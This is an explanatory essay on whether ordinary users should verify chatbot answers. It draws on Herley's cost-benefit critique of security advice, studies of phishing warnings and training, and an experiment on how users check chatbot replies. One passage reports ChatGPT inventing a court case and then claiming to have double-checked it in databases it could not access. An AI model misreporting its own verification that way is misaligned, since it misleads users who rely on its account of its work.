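# Should ordinary users be asked to verify AI answers?

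## The advice to check chatbot answers and what a check involves

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and some of what they write is false. The companies that make these chatbots or offer them to the public (the providers) tell users that the chatbot can make mistakes and that its answers need checking. This advice appears in a short, permanent notice inside the product and at more length in the help pages. Checking, or verifying, an answer means comparing it with an independent source before relying on it.

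Hardly anyone checks every chatbot answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users, in which 14 said they always verified chatbot responses, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they sometimes did. In 2009, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore computer security advice are often behaving rationally, because the burden of following it outweighs the benefit. Whether his argument applies to chatbots depends on what a check requires and what it prevents.

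### The notices and the people who see them

Providers word the advice quite differently. Gemini conversations carry a persistent footnote, which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Read literally, that applies to every answer. ChatGPT's notice is narrower. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quoted it in 2025 as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

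The help pages go further. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* describes ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and asks users always to verify quotes, data, technical information and references to outside documents. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns against treating Claude as "a singular source of truth" and asks users to "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes advice". Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* asks users to double-check responses about people specifically. For medicine, law and finance, it tells users not to rely on Gemini as professional advice, which rules out a use instead of asking for a check. The companies' terms of service make some of these instructions contractual.

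None of these texts gives an error rate or indicates how long a check should take. Users have to work out for themselves what counts as "important" or "high-stakes".

Such a notice is meant to reduce overreliance, which Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, define as accepting incorrect AI answers. The opposite fault, underreliance, is rejecting correct ones. Microsoft, in *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, gives Gemini's disclaimer as an example of a technique that may help, but cautions that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them on real users.

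Many people now receive this advice. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) covered 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, when the question was slightly different. The most common use was searching for information, which 86% of chatbot users, or 42% of all adults, did. Among chatbot users, 42% used them for medical advice and 27% for news, while 63% of those with a job used them for work tasks. About a quarter of all adults used a chatbot daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), and 60% read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. More adults read these summaries than use chatbots, so some people with an AI answer to check don't use chatbots.

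### The steps of a check

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a particular suitcase is allowed in the cabin on a particular flight, and the chatbot answers in four paragraphs. Checking the answer takes five steps, and each can go wrong.

The traveller first has to choose which claim to check. Yazan and colleagues cite research that found claims worth checking in 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations, and conclude that nobody can realistically verify them all. The sensible choice is the claim the decision depends on, here the size limit, which is not always the one that looks doubtful.

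The next step is to find an independent source, meaning one whose mistakes, if any, would arise separately from the chatbot's. The airline's own baggage page qualifies. A link that the chatbot supplies can qualify too, provided the traveller opens the page and reads it. OpenAI says in *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* that ChatGPT may misunderstand a source, mix details from different places, misquote, or fill a gap with something plausible. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to websites that did not exist. Reading a page the chatbot chose tests whether the answer matches that page, but not whether a better page would contradict both.

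The traveller must then judge the source, and people have no common standard for doing so. Some of Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees thought one credible source was enough, while others wanted many, in one case "at least 10 good sources". Searching can even mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which looking a story up online raised the probability of rating false or misleading articles as true by 18 to 22%. People with low digital literacy were especially likely to find unreliable results.

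Comparing the answer with the source is quick when both give a single number. It takes longer when the airline's page lists different limits for different fares, because the chatbot's figure may be correct for a fare the traveller didn't buy.

If the two agree, the check is over. If they disagree, the traveller has to settle the conflict, perhaps by finding a third source or ringing the airline. A careless decision can produce a false correction, in which the user replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

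OpenAI gives this advice in *Responsible and safe use*: "Check citations, open links, and verify details before relying on responses." Following it takes more work than the sentence suggests. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted that they probably wouldn't check answers when in a rush because of the extra work. Asked whether fact-checking AI responses takes too much time, survey respondents in the same study averaged 2.92, near the middle of the scale.

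### Why asking the same chatbot again is not a check

Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" takes a few seconds, and the reply often sounds like the result of a check. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to an exchange in which ChatGPT had invented a court case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When questioned, it apologised for the confusion, reported "double-checking", and said the case was in two legal databases, neither of which it could access. Today's ChatGPT can search the web, so asking again may produce new evidence. That evidence is the page it finds, which the user still has to read.

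Getting the same answer from a chatbot repeatedly, without new evidence, does little to show that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered the same question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in those cases the favoured answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard, so that error rate is not a guide to everyday use now. But any model that has absorbed a misconception can repeat it on each new attempt.

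Newer models reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the effect of this by switching the reasoning mode on and off in two sizes of the open model Qwen3, keeping everything else fixed. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, and the number of problems on which a model was right less than half the time fell by a factor of 2.7. But the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match rose in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger model on the science questions. A user of a reasoning model therefore meets fewer errors, but asking again is less likely to expose them.

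Pushing back differs slightly from asking again, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that asserting a mistake without giving a reason made models abandon correct answers, while neither these challenges nor re-asking repaired wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can prompt a real correction if the model has room to reason before it replies. Even then, the user cannot tell whether a changed answer means the model corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer.

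Asking a second company's chatbot is a better check, but its errors are only partly independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among more accurate models. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Disagreement between two chatbots is therefore a useful warning, but their agreement is less reassuring than it appears.

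### When a check is worth making

A check has a cost every time and a benefit only some of the time. The checking rule puts the two on one scale. A check is worth making when

$$p \times s \times H > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the answer contains a harmful error. This is smaller than the chance that it contains any error, because some errors, such as a wrong date in idle conversation, harm nobody. The chance that the check corrects the harmful error, if there is one, is *s*. It depends on all five steps going well, so a search that ends on a bad website has a low *s* however long it took. *H* is the loss that the user avoids by catching the error in time, such as the fee for an oversized bag at the gate. And *c* is what the user gives up to do the check, mostly time and attention, measured in the same units as *H*.

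The rule follows from comparing two expected losses. A user who does not check has an expected loss of *p* × *H*. A user who checks always loses *c*, plus an expected *p* × (1 − *s*) × *H* from errors the check misses. Checking has the smaller expected loss when *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*H* is less than *pH*, which rearranges to the rule above.

Because the three terms on the left multiply, a large loss does not justify a check on its own. The product stays small if the answer is almost certainly right or the user has no way to find out that it is wrong. The providers' advice mostly concerns *H*, with words like "important" and "high-stakes", while OpenAI's test for dropping the advice concerns *p*. In an interview that Free Press Journal reported in *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, promised to keep telling users to double-check "until we are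 provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". According to that report, GPT-5, the model at the time, was wrong about 10% of the time. By Turley's standard, the advice would still apply to a recipe as long as ChatGPT fell short of experts in some unrelated field, regardless of the time and effort the check took.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI programs that pass work to one another, where each program can inspect its input more or less thoroughly. A more thorough inspection is worthwhile when its extra cost is no greater than the extra loss it prevents. By the same reasoning, a person checking a chatbot's answer may find it worthwhile to open one web page but not a second, since the second takes about as much effort and usually adds less to *s*.

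*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, and the model includes this extra work in the decision. It predicts that a small improvement in the AI can make a worker switch abruptly from checking its output to accepting it unchecked. If chatbot users decide in a similar way, some would probably stop checking suddenly as answers improve, without having become lazier.

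The simple rule has two weaknesses. It omits false corrections, whose expected loss should be added to *c*. It also requires the user to estimate *p* before checking, even though the user is checking because they cannot tell whether this particular answer is wrong. A general error rate helps a little, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

### Whether checking pays, whether people do it, and whether it is fair to ask

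Arguments about the advice often run together three questions that need different evidence.

The checking rule helps determine whether a check is worth the user's time and effort, given the losses a wrong answer could cause. The result will differ between a film's release date and a drug dose. Surveys and experiments can establish whether users do check, although survey respondents may overstate how often they do. A low rate of checking does not by itself show that users are careless; that would also require showing that the checks they skipped were worth the effort.

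Whether it is fair to ask users to check depends on who should carry the burden, and the answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. Some losses fall on people other than the user, as when someone passes on a wrong answer to a relative who acts on it. It may then be reasonable to ask for a check that isn't worth the effort to the person making it. Among Warren and colleagues' respondents, 52.2% gave accuracy before sharing as a reason for double-checking, so many users already accept some duty of this sort. In other cases a check might be worth the user's effort but still be unreasonable to demand, because the provider could have removed the error for everybody with less effort than millions of separate checks take. The burden also varies by skill, since a user who searches badly faces a higher *c* and a lower *s* than a skilled one does for the same question, though both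 see the same notice at the bottom of the screen.

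## What security research found about advice that users skip

Long before chatbots appeared, computer security specialists told ordinary people to choose strong passwords, inspect web addresses and heed browser warnings. Many people did none of these things, and specialists often blamed laziness or ignorance. Herley (2009) defended the users in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, using estimates of time and money.

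### The limit on what advice can save

Herley points out that security advice goes to everybody and takes effort to follow every day, while attacks harm only a few people in a given year. Even perfect advice cannot save more than those victims would have lost. If victims are rare, the effort of a daily task for the whole population easily outweighs that benefit.

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss per user is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses up more time than the attack does, however well it works.

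To put this generally, let *p* be the share of users who suffer the attack in a year and *H* the harm to each of them. Advice that lowers *p* by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* × *H*. Herley's condition for worthwhile advice is

$$\Delta\text{Cost} < \Delta p \times H$$

where ΔCost is the extra effort the advice demands of the average user over the year. This is the checking rule applied to a year of precautions instead of a single answer. Δ*p* combines the chance of harm with the chance that the precaution prevents it, as *p* × *s* does in that rule. According to Herley, security specialists had been applying a much weaker test, under which any reduction in risk justified the advice. Almost every precaution passes that test, because it puts no value on the user's time.

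Advice fails Herley's condition when its burden on users exceeds Δ*p* × *H*, because those who follow it lose more than they gain. If the burden exceeds even *p* × *H*, the entire harm from the attack, users would be better off with the attack and no advice. Herley puts some common advice in this second group and says it has done little damage only because users ignore it.

Economists normally use "externalities", the word in Herley's title, for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory. Herley applies it to all the indirect costs of online crime that the criminal does not bear. He cites a spam campaign of 350 million messages that produced $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds, the recipients together lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage. In this usage, the effort a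 person puts into avoiding fraud is also an externality of fraud, even though that person chooses to make it and benefits from it.

This usage draws attention away from externalities in the ordinary sense. In a comment on *Rational Ignorance*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post about Herley's paper, Patrick Sweeney objected that attackers collect hacked computers to attack other people's systems. A user who weighs only their own losses ignores that damage. Herley's condition accounts for it only if *H* includes harm to others, but his worked examples count only what victims and their banks lose.

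### A minute a day against phishing

Phishing is a fraud in which a message or website imitates a bank, shop or other trusted organisation to steal passwords. The standard advice was to check the web address before logging in, at first for obvious misspellings. Fraudsters then replaced the last letter of "paypal" with the digit 1, or put PayPal's genuine address at the front of a longer one that led elsewhere. Users now had to know that a hyphen and a dot mean different things in an address, and that the part showing who controls a site comes at the end of its name. They also had to know exceptions, such as Bank of Ireland's real online banking address, which did not contain the bank's name. A user who learned all this could recognise some fraudulent sites but could never be certain that a site was genuine.

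Herley took from earlier research, some of it his own, an estimate that phishing claimed 0.37% of users a year, and supposed that each victim lost 10 hours sorting things out. The average loss per user is then

$$0.0037 \times 10 \times 60 = 2.22 \text{ minutes a year}$$

A user who spends one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing gives up 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average time spent cleaning up after it. Herley valued an hour at $14.50, twice the minimum wage, and assumed 180 million American adults online, so an hour of everyone's time is worth $2.6 billion. At that rate, cleaning up after phishing costs $96 million a year, and a minute a day of prevention costs $15.9 billion.

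He also expressed the result as a daily limit of 0.36 seconds for advice that halves the risk of phishing. But that figure is the whole expected loss spread over the year. Advice that halves the risk would have to take less than 0.18 seconds a day to be worthwhile, so his case is stronger than he made it appear.

The inputs to this calculation are rough, and Herley complained that nobody had good data on how often attacks succeed. But better data would be unlikely to justify advice that takes a minute a day. If each victim lost 10 hours, 61% of users would have to fall victim every year before the advice saved more time than it took. If 0.37% of users fell victim each year, each victim would have to lose more than 1,600 hours.

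Herley's one-minute figure is easier to dispute, because a user needs to inspect only the addresses that matter, such as the page that opens when an email asks for a password. Five seconds once a fortnight comes to a little over two minutes a year, which is close to the average loss from phishing, so the habit would roughly break even if it always worked. Herley's calculation is therefore a strong argument against constant vigilance, but a much weaker one against a brief look at the right moment.

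Herley based his ceiling on the losses that remained after banks, browsers and some careful users had already stopped part of the fraud. Those losses limit what additional advice could save, but they don't show what would happen if everybody abandoned the precautions they already took. Herley would presumably reply that few people were taking them. He noted that the paper was not meant to encourage users to ignore security advice. He accepted that much of the advice reduced risk, but doubted that the reduction was worth the effort.

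### Passwords and certificate warnings

Herley listed seven common password rules. A password should be long, mix different kinds of characters and avoid dictionary words. The user should not write it down, share it or use it on more than one site, and should change it often. The average user had 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, so a separate password for each would have meant remembering almost four times as many.

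In return, the password rules protected people from rather little. If a site locks an account after a few wrong guesses, even a six-digit number is hard enough to guess. Even the strongest password gives no protection when its owner types it into a fake site or a hidden program records their keystrokes. Frequent password changes help only if the thief waits before using a stolen password.

Herley considered the risk from using the same password on several sites minor, but that judgement is out of date. Attackers now routinely take passwords stolen from one site and try them automatically on many others, and security agencies treat separate passwords as one of the more valuable precautions. Whether advice is worth following can change as the harm it prevents becomes more or less common.

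Certificate warnings had the weakest case. A website presents a digital certificate to prove its identity, and the browser shows a warning when it cannot confirm the certificate. In 2009, nearly all these warnings came from expired or badly configured certificates on legitimate sites. Most phishing sites had no certificate, since a faulty one would have triggered a warning and alarmed the victim. Herley concluded that virtually all the warnings users saw were false alarms, and he knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anybody.

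Real attacks have since triggered some of these warnings. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) mention in *Improving SSL Warnings* that Syrian users saw warnings when the country's telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and that other warnings alerted people in China to attacks on Google and GitHub. Such cases barely change the average risk for all internet users, but a Syrian dissident may face a high chance of attack and may be imprisoned as a result.

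### Who pays for the loss, and how users see the risk

A user's incentive to take precautions also depends on who bears the loss. Herley pointed out that American banks generally refunded customers for online theft, and that several large ones promised full refunds. Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers, backed these promises. As he described it in 2009, the rule limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovering the loss. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, did not raise the limit.

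For a customer with this protection, *H* is mostly the time spent dealing with the bank. Customers who checked web addresses to avoid fraud were largely protecting the bank's money. Herley estimated all direct US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Even if users had borne the whole loss, avoiding it could not have justified much effort.

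Regulation E covers only transfers that the customer did not authorise, so it generally leaves out people whom a fraudster has talked into sending the money themselves. A refund also shifts a loss to the bank without removing it. A customer may therefore act sensibly in ignoring a risk that the bank covers, even when a cheap precaution would benefit the bank and its customers as a whole. For this reason, Herley also compared costs and losses across the whole population, and the daily minute still costs more than 250 times as much as the direct losses.

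The Shostack + Friends post drew a different conclusion from Herley's figures. It proposed pooling the risk of rare but serious harms through insurance, perhaps at a dollar per person per year, instead of asking everyone to prevent them. Herley, whose paper had considered only prevention, replied in the comments that he found such alternatives very promising.

Herley also thought that specialists and users judged the size of the risk differently. Specialists described the worst case, in which an attacker intercepts the connection and empties the account, while users responded to their usual experience, in which nothing went wrong. The worst-case harm is 1/*p* times the average, where *p* is the fraction of users harmed. For phishing, that ratio is about 270. People who hear about disasters for years without experiencing one have some reason to discount the next warning.

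He ended with five recommendations for people who give advice:

- They should find out how much harm users actually suffer, and above all how many become victims.
- They should keep the cost of advice in proportion to that number, and aim it at the people most at risk where possible.
- They should withdraw advice that has stopped being useful.
- They should rank what remains, since users cannot follow all of it and will otherwise choose blindly.
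- They should treat users' time as valuable.

### Whether users really weigh the cost

Herley's arithmetic can show that ignoring a piece of advice was sensible, but not that people ignored it for that reason. At one point he treats users' refusal to follow advice as proof that they weighed its costs against its benefits and found the costs too high. But a person who has never thought about phishing, or who wrongly believes that antivirus software prevents it, would also ignore the advice. To find out whether people weigh the risk, a researcher has to vary it and see whether their behaviour changes.

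*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) describes an experiment with a simulated bank account. The researchers recruited 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of these, 125 finished the first five-day round and 107 finished a second. Participants could collect up to $5 in real money if they logged in regularly, but a program "hacked" accounts at random, and anyone hacked lost everything in their account. Before starting, participants learned whether their chance of being hacked was 1%, 20% or 50%. They could then turn on two-factor authentication, which meant entering a code from a text message at each login. The researchers told them whether this would stop 50% or 90% of attacks.

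This design made both the benefit and the cost of the codes measurable. The benefit was the chance of being hacked, multiplied by the protection the codes gave and by $5. The cost was the extra time they took, valued at $4.97 an hour, an estimate of what such workers earned. In the lowest-risk condition, the codes were worth 2.5 cents, or about 18 seconds of a participant's time, and turning them on was never worthwhile. In the highest-risk condition, they were worth $2.25, and turning them on was always worthwhile.

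Overall, 48% of participants made the better choice in the first round and 58% in the second. There were two options, so random guessing would have been right half the time. People did better when more was at stake. In the highest-risk condition, 63% chose correctly in the first round and 75% in the second, compared with 33% and 46% in the lowest-risk condition.

The low-risk participants erred in the opposite direction from Herley's users. In the first round, two thirds of them turned on protection that was not worth their time, about the same share as at the highest risk. The lowest-risk and highest-risk groups differed clearly only in the second round. In the researchers' statistical model, which covered all conditions, people were more likely to turn the codes on when they heard of a higher risk or better protection. Habit mattered more, as a participant's first choice was by far the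 best predictor of the second.

Redmiles and colleagues call this bounded rationality, meaning that people consider some of the relevant facts but not all of them. Participants in their experiment had an easier decision than real users do, because they knew the exact probabilities and faced a purely financial loss. Real users know neither *p* nor Δ*p*. The results therefore give some support to the idea that people respond to costs and risks, but they don't support Herley's bolder claim that users understand the risks better than experts do.

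Evidence from workplaces is similarly mixed. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on 126 interviews at a large energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees. One survey question described a team that needed to share restricted files before a deadline, when arranging proper access would take about a week. The most common answer, at 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone on the team's mailing list. The people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option. They knowingly accepted a possible danger to avoid a certain delay, much as Herley would expect.

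Other employees had misunderstood the danger. Some thought that deleting files from a memory stick made them unrecoverable, or that a Windows password would protect the files on a lost laptop. Their choices may have been reasonable given what they believed, but their estimate of *p* was wrong. Others could not comply, for instance because the company's encrypted memory sticks were too small for the files. Researchers could not have told any of these employees apart from those who had weighed the risk correctly by looking at low compliance alone.

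### The compliance budget

Herley mostly assessed each piece of advice separately, but people receive all of it together. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the personal burdens and benefits of complying, along with what they think it does for the company. Employees have a limited amount of effort to give to security, which the researchers called the compliance budget. They recommended that managers plan its use as they would a financial budget.

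The idea explains why people skip advice that would pass Herley's condition by itself. Employees have other work to do, and each login or encryption step takes effort away from it. Once they are putting as much effort into security as they are willing to, they can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one. New advice then has to be worth more than the precaution it replaces, which is a stricter requirement than being worth the effort it takes. Herley reported that the US government's computer emergency team offered 51 security tips, each with at least a page of explanation. Nobody was likely to follow all 51, and the list gave little help in choosing among them.

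People who issue security advice also have little reason to limit how much they give. Herley compared users' attention to a common pasture on which every villager grazes too many animals. A website that adds a password rule gets any benefit the rule brings, but the rule uses up some of the limited effort that users have for all websites.

Seventeen interviews can show that employees talk about security in this way, but they can't show how large the budget is or how quickly it runs out. The interviews and survey by Kirlappos and colleagues support the general idea with a larger sample, but they don't measure a budget either. Herley had worked through three cases, and *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) later set out a formal method for identifying the burdens and benefits of any type of security advice.

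### Averages hide the people most at risk

A precaution can be worthwhile for some users even if it wastes the average user's time. Redmiles and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical two-factor authentication scheme for Mechanical Turk. They used real data on how much workers earned and how often they logged in, but assumed that a quarter of workers had weak passwords and a 20% chance of being hacked in a year, while the rest had a 1% chance. If every worker used two-factor authentication, 1,000 workers would spend time worth $275 a week to avoid losses of $148. If only those who stood to gain from it did so, they would spend time worth $32 a week to avoid losses of $128.

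The researchers chose the risks arbitrarily, so the dollar amounts mean little. But the example shows why an average is not enough to decide who should follow a piece of advice. Herley's figure of 2.22 minutes could result from every user running the same small risk or from a small group running a large one.

Some people seem to be persistently easier to fool. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked the link in one test had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. When the researchers separated the effect of the click itself from lasting differences between people, they found that the lasting differences explained most of the repeat clicking. Having clicked raised the chance of clicking again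 by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

This supports Herley's suggestion that advice should go to the people most at risk. It also suggests that telling them about their mistake may not be enough, because whatever makes them vulnerable, such as a hurried job or little technical knowledge, is still there afterwards.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

A few years after Herley treated certificate warnings as hopeless, field data from browsers showed that users did not ignore all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted what people did after more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during May and June 2013. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about phishing sites and malicious software, depending on the browser and the type of warning. They continued past 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

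The pattern partly fits Herley's theory. People paid more attention to phishing and malware warnings because these were almost always right, while many certificate warnings were false alarms. But false alarms do not easily explain why Chrome users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. The two browsers presented the warnings differently, and getting past one took three clicks in Firefox but only one in Chrome.

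Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning and compared several versions on users of its test releases. With the old warning, 30.9% of people turned back. Simpler wording in the old layout barely raised that figure, to 32.1%, but combining the new wording with a new layout raised it to 58.3%. The new layout had a bright blue button leading back to safety, and users who wanted to continue first had to click a plain link marked "Advanced". After Google released the new design to everyone, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

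Understanding was not the reason people heeded the warning. In a separate survey, the researchers asked what might happen to someone who ignored it while checking email, and gave two possible answers. With the new wording, 49.2% chose the right answer, up from 37.7% with the old wording but no better than guessing. Felt and colleagues' main goal was to help users make an informed decision, and they acknowledged that they had failed.

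These results are evidence that warnings can influence users. They do not show that users benefited from heeding the warning, because the browser data could not distinguish real attacks from false alarms. The new design presumably turned some people away from safe sites.

A browser warning also takes far less of users' time than the advice Herley attacked. It appears only when software has detected a possible problem, and most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month. Half of the time, they decided within about two seconds. Herley allowed 0.36 seconds a day for phishing advice, or about 11 seconds a month, so a few seconds a month is within that limit. Such a warning can be worth heeding even when the attack is rare, as long as false alarms do not outnumber real ones too heavily.

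### Training that barely changed behaviour

Many employers try to teach staff to recognise phishing, usually by sending fake phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Herley had spoken well of such lessons because they reach the people who need them and take no time from anyone else.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an ordinary error page. The other four groups each received a different kind of lesson, which was either general or about the specific email, and either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

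Training made people 9.5% less likely to click, a difference of just 1.7 percentage points in the average click rate. The content of the email mattered much more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked in a message about an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An attacker could therefore cancel out the benefit of training many times over by writing a better email. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's required annual security training also clicked about as often as those who had completed it long before.

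More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click in later tests than people who received one and did not finish it. The lesson may have helped, or the people who finished may already have been more careful. Employees who completed several of the reading-only lessons were more likely to click later, but they may already have been more prone to clicking, since employees had to fall for several emails to receive several lessons.

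Hydari and colleagues found that some people are more vulnerable than others, but the trial also showed that a programme that teaches only those who have already clicked misses many who will click later. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked in any of the first seven emails.

Herley's argument was mainly about cost, while Ho and colleagues found that Δ*p*, on the other side of his condition, was very small. Their trial measured clicks on harmless test emails, so it can't tell us how much money or data the training saved. It does show that repeating advice to people just as they make a mistake, which seems like the ideal time, may change little.

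### Software that took over the work

While researchers argued about how to persuade users to follow security advice, engineers made some of the tasks unnecessary. Herley noted that in 2009, a person who wanted a protected connection to PayPal had to type the full address, including "https", or use a bookmark that contained it. Typing "paypal" into the browser sent the first request unencrypted, which an attacker could exploit. Websites can now get free certificates, renew them automatically, and instruct browsers to refuse unencrypted connections. Browsers also commonly try the encrypted version first, so users get the protection without having to choose it.

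Browsers also took over much of the job of spotting dangerous sites. Akhawe and Felt describe how Chrome and Firefox regularly downloaded a list of suspicious addresses from Google's Safe Browsing service. When a user tried to open a listed page, the browser checked with Google that the entry was still current before showing a warning. If an otherwise normal page tried to load content from a listed address, Firefox blocked that content without interrupting the user. One organisation maintains the list, and every user of those browsers benefits. A new phishing site can still deceive people before it is listed.

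Password managers relieve users of two of the tasks on Herley's list. They create a different random password for each account and remember them all, so the user no longer has to choose between reusing passwords and memorising 25 of them. They also offer a password only at the address where the user saved it. A fake PayPal site with a convincing name may fool a person, but the program compares the addresses character by character and doesn't offer the password. The user can still bypass this protection by copying the password by hand.

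Passkeys close that gap by replacing the password. When someone creates a passkey, their device generates two linked cryptographic keys, gives one to the website and keeps the other secret. At each login, the website sends a new random message, which the device signs with the secret key after the owner approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device signs only for the website the passkey was created for, so a fake site gets nothing it can use, and the user has no password to reveal. People still have to set up passkeys and arrange a way to get back into their accounts if they lose the device.

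Official password rules also changed, partly because of research on the burden they put on users. University College London's *Human-centred security policy* (2021) describes how work by Angela Sasse and her colleagues, including the compliance budget, influenced British government guidance from 2015. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later called the earlier guidance unworkable, citing Sasse's calculation that following it was like memorising a new 600-digit number every month. In 2017 Bill Burr, who had written the 2003 American manual behind many of the old rules, said he regretted them. He had advised people to change their passwords every 90 days.

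That manual came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets security standards for federal computer systems. Services that follow NIST's current guidelines, revised in 2025, may not require regular password changes, but they must require a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. They may not require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols, though a password that is an account's only protection must have at least 15 characters. The services themselves must check each new password against a list of common and stolen ones, and they must let people use password managers.

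In each of these cases, a program could take over because it had something definite to check against, such as a list of addresses or a record of stolen passwords, but a chatbot's answer often has no such reference. Phishing also continues. Fraudsters can still phone victims and persuade them to transfer money, and no password manager or passkey will stop a customer who has logged in to the right bank and wants to make the payment.

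## Who checks chatbot answers and whether checking helps

Checking a chatbot's answer still falls mostly to the user. Researchers can ask people in surveys how often they do this, but it is more reliable to give them questions and a chatbot and record which other pages they open.

### An experiment that recorded the pages people opened

Yazan and colleagues did this with 199 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and links to its sources. Participants could send the chatbot further messages, click a button below the answer to open a Google search for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

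The researchers prepared the chatbot's first answers so that each participant saw three right and three wrong, in a random arrangement. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads malaria but does not eat people.

On each question, between 62% and 64% of participants opened at least one other page. Most participants were consistent across the six questions. Leaving aside AI tools, 82 opened a web page for all of them, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Fewer participants used other AI tools, including the AI summaries in Google's results, and 59% never opened one. Hardly anybody followed the chatbot's own links, although OpenAI advises users to open them. These links accounted for 1% of the ordinary web pages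 that participants visited.

Participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. They evidently could not tell from reading an answer whether it needed a check, which makes the checking rule hard to follow, because users must estimate *p* before they check. Knowing more about AI did not make people check more, and neither did the chatbot's tone, which was friendly and full of emojis for some participants and neutral for others.

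Trust was the best predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that users' existing attitudes largely determine whether they check. But the researchers measured trust after the six questions. By then, participants who had checked might have caught the chatbot in three mistakes and trusted it less as a result. The same doubt applies to the only other predictor of visits to ordinary web pages, a belief that the question was hard for the chatbot, because participants rated difficulty after they had answered.

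### What the checks achieved

Free access to the web did not protect participants from the chatbot's mistakes. Their odds of choosing the correct answer were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. If half of them would answer a question correctly after seeing a wrong answer from the chatbot, about 89% would do so after seeing a correct one.

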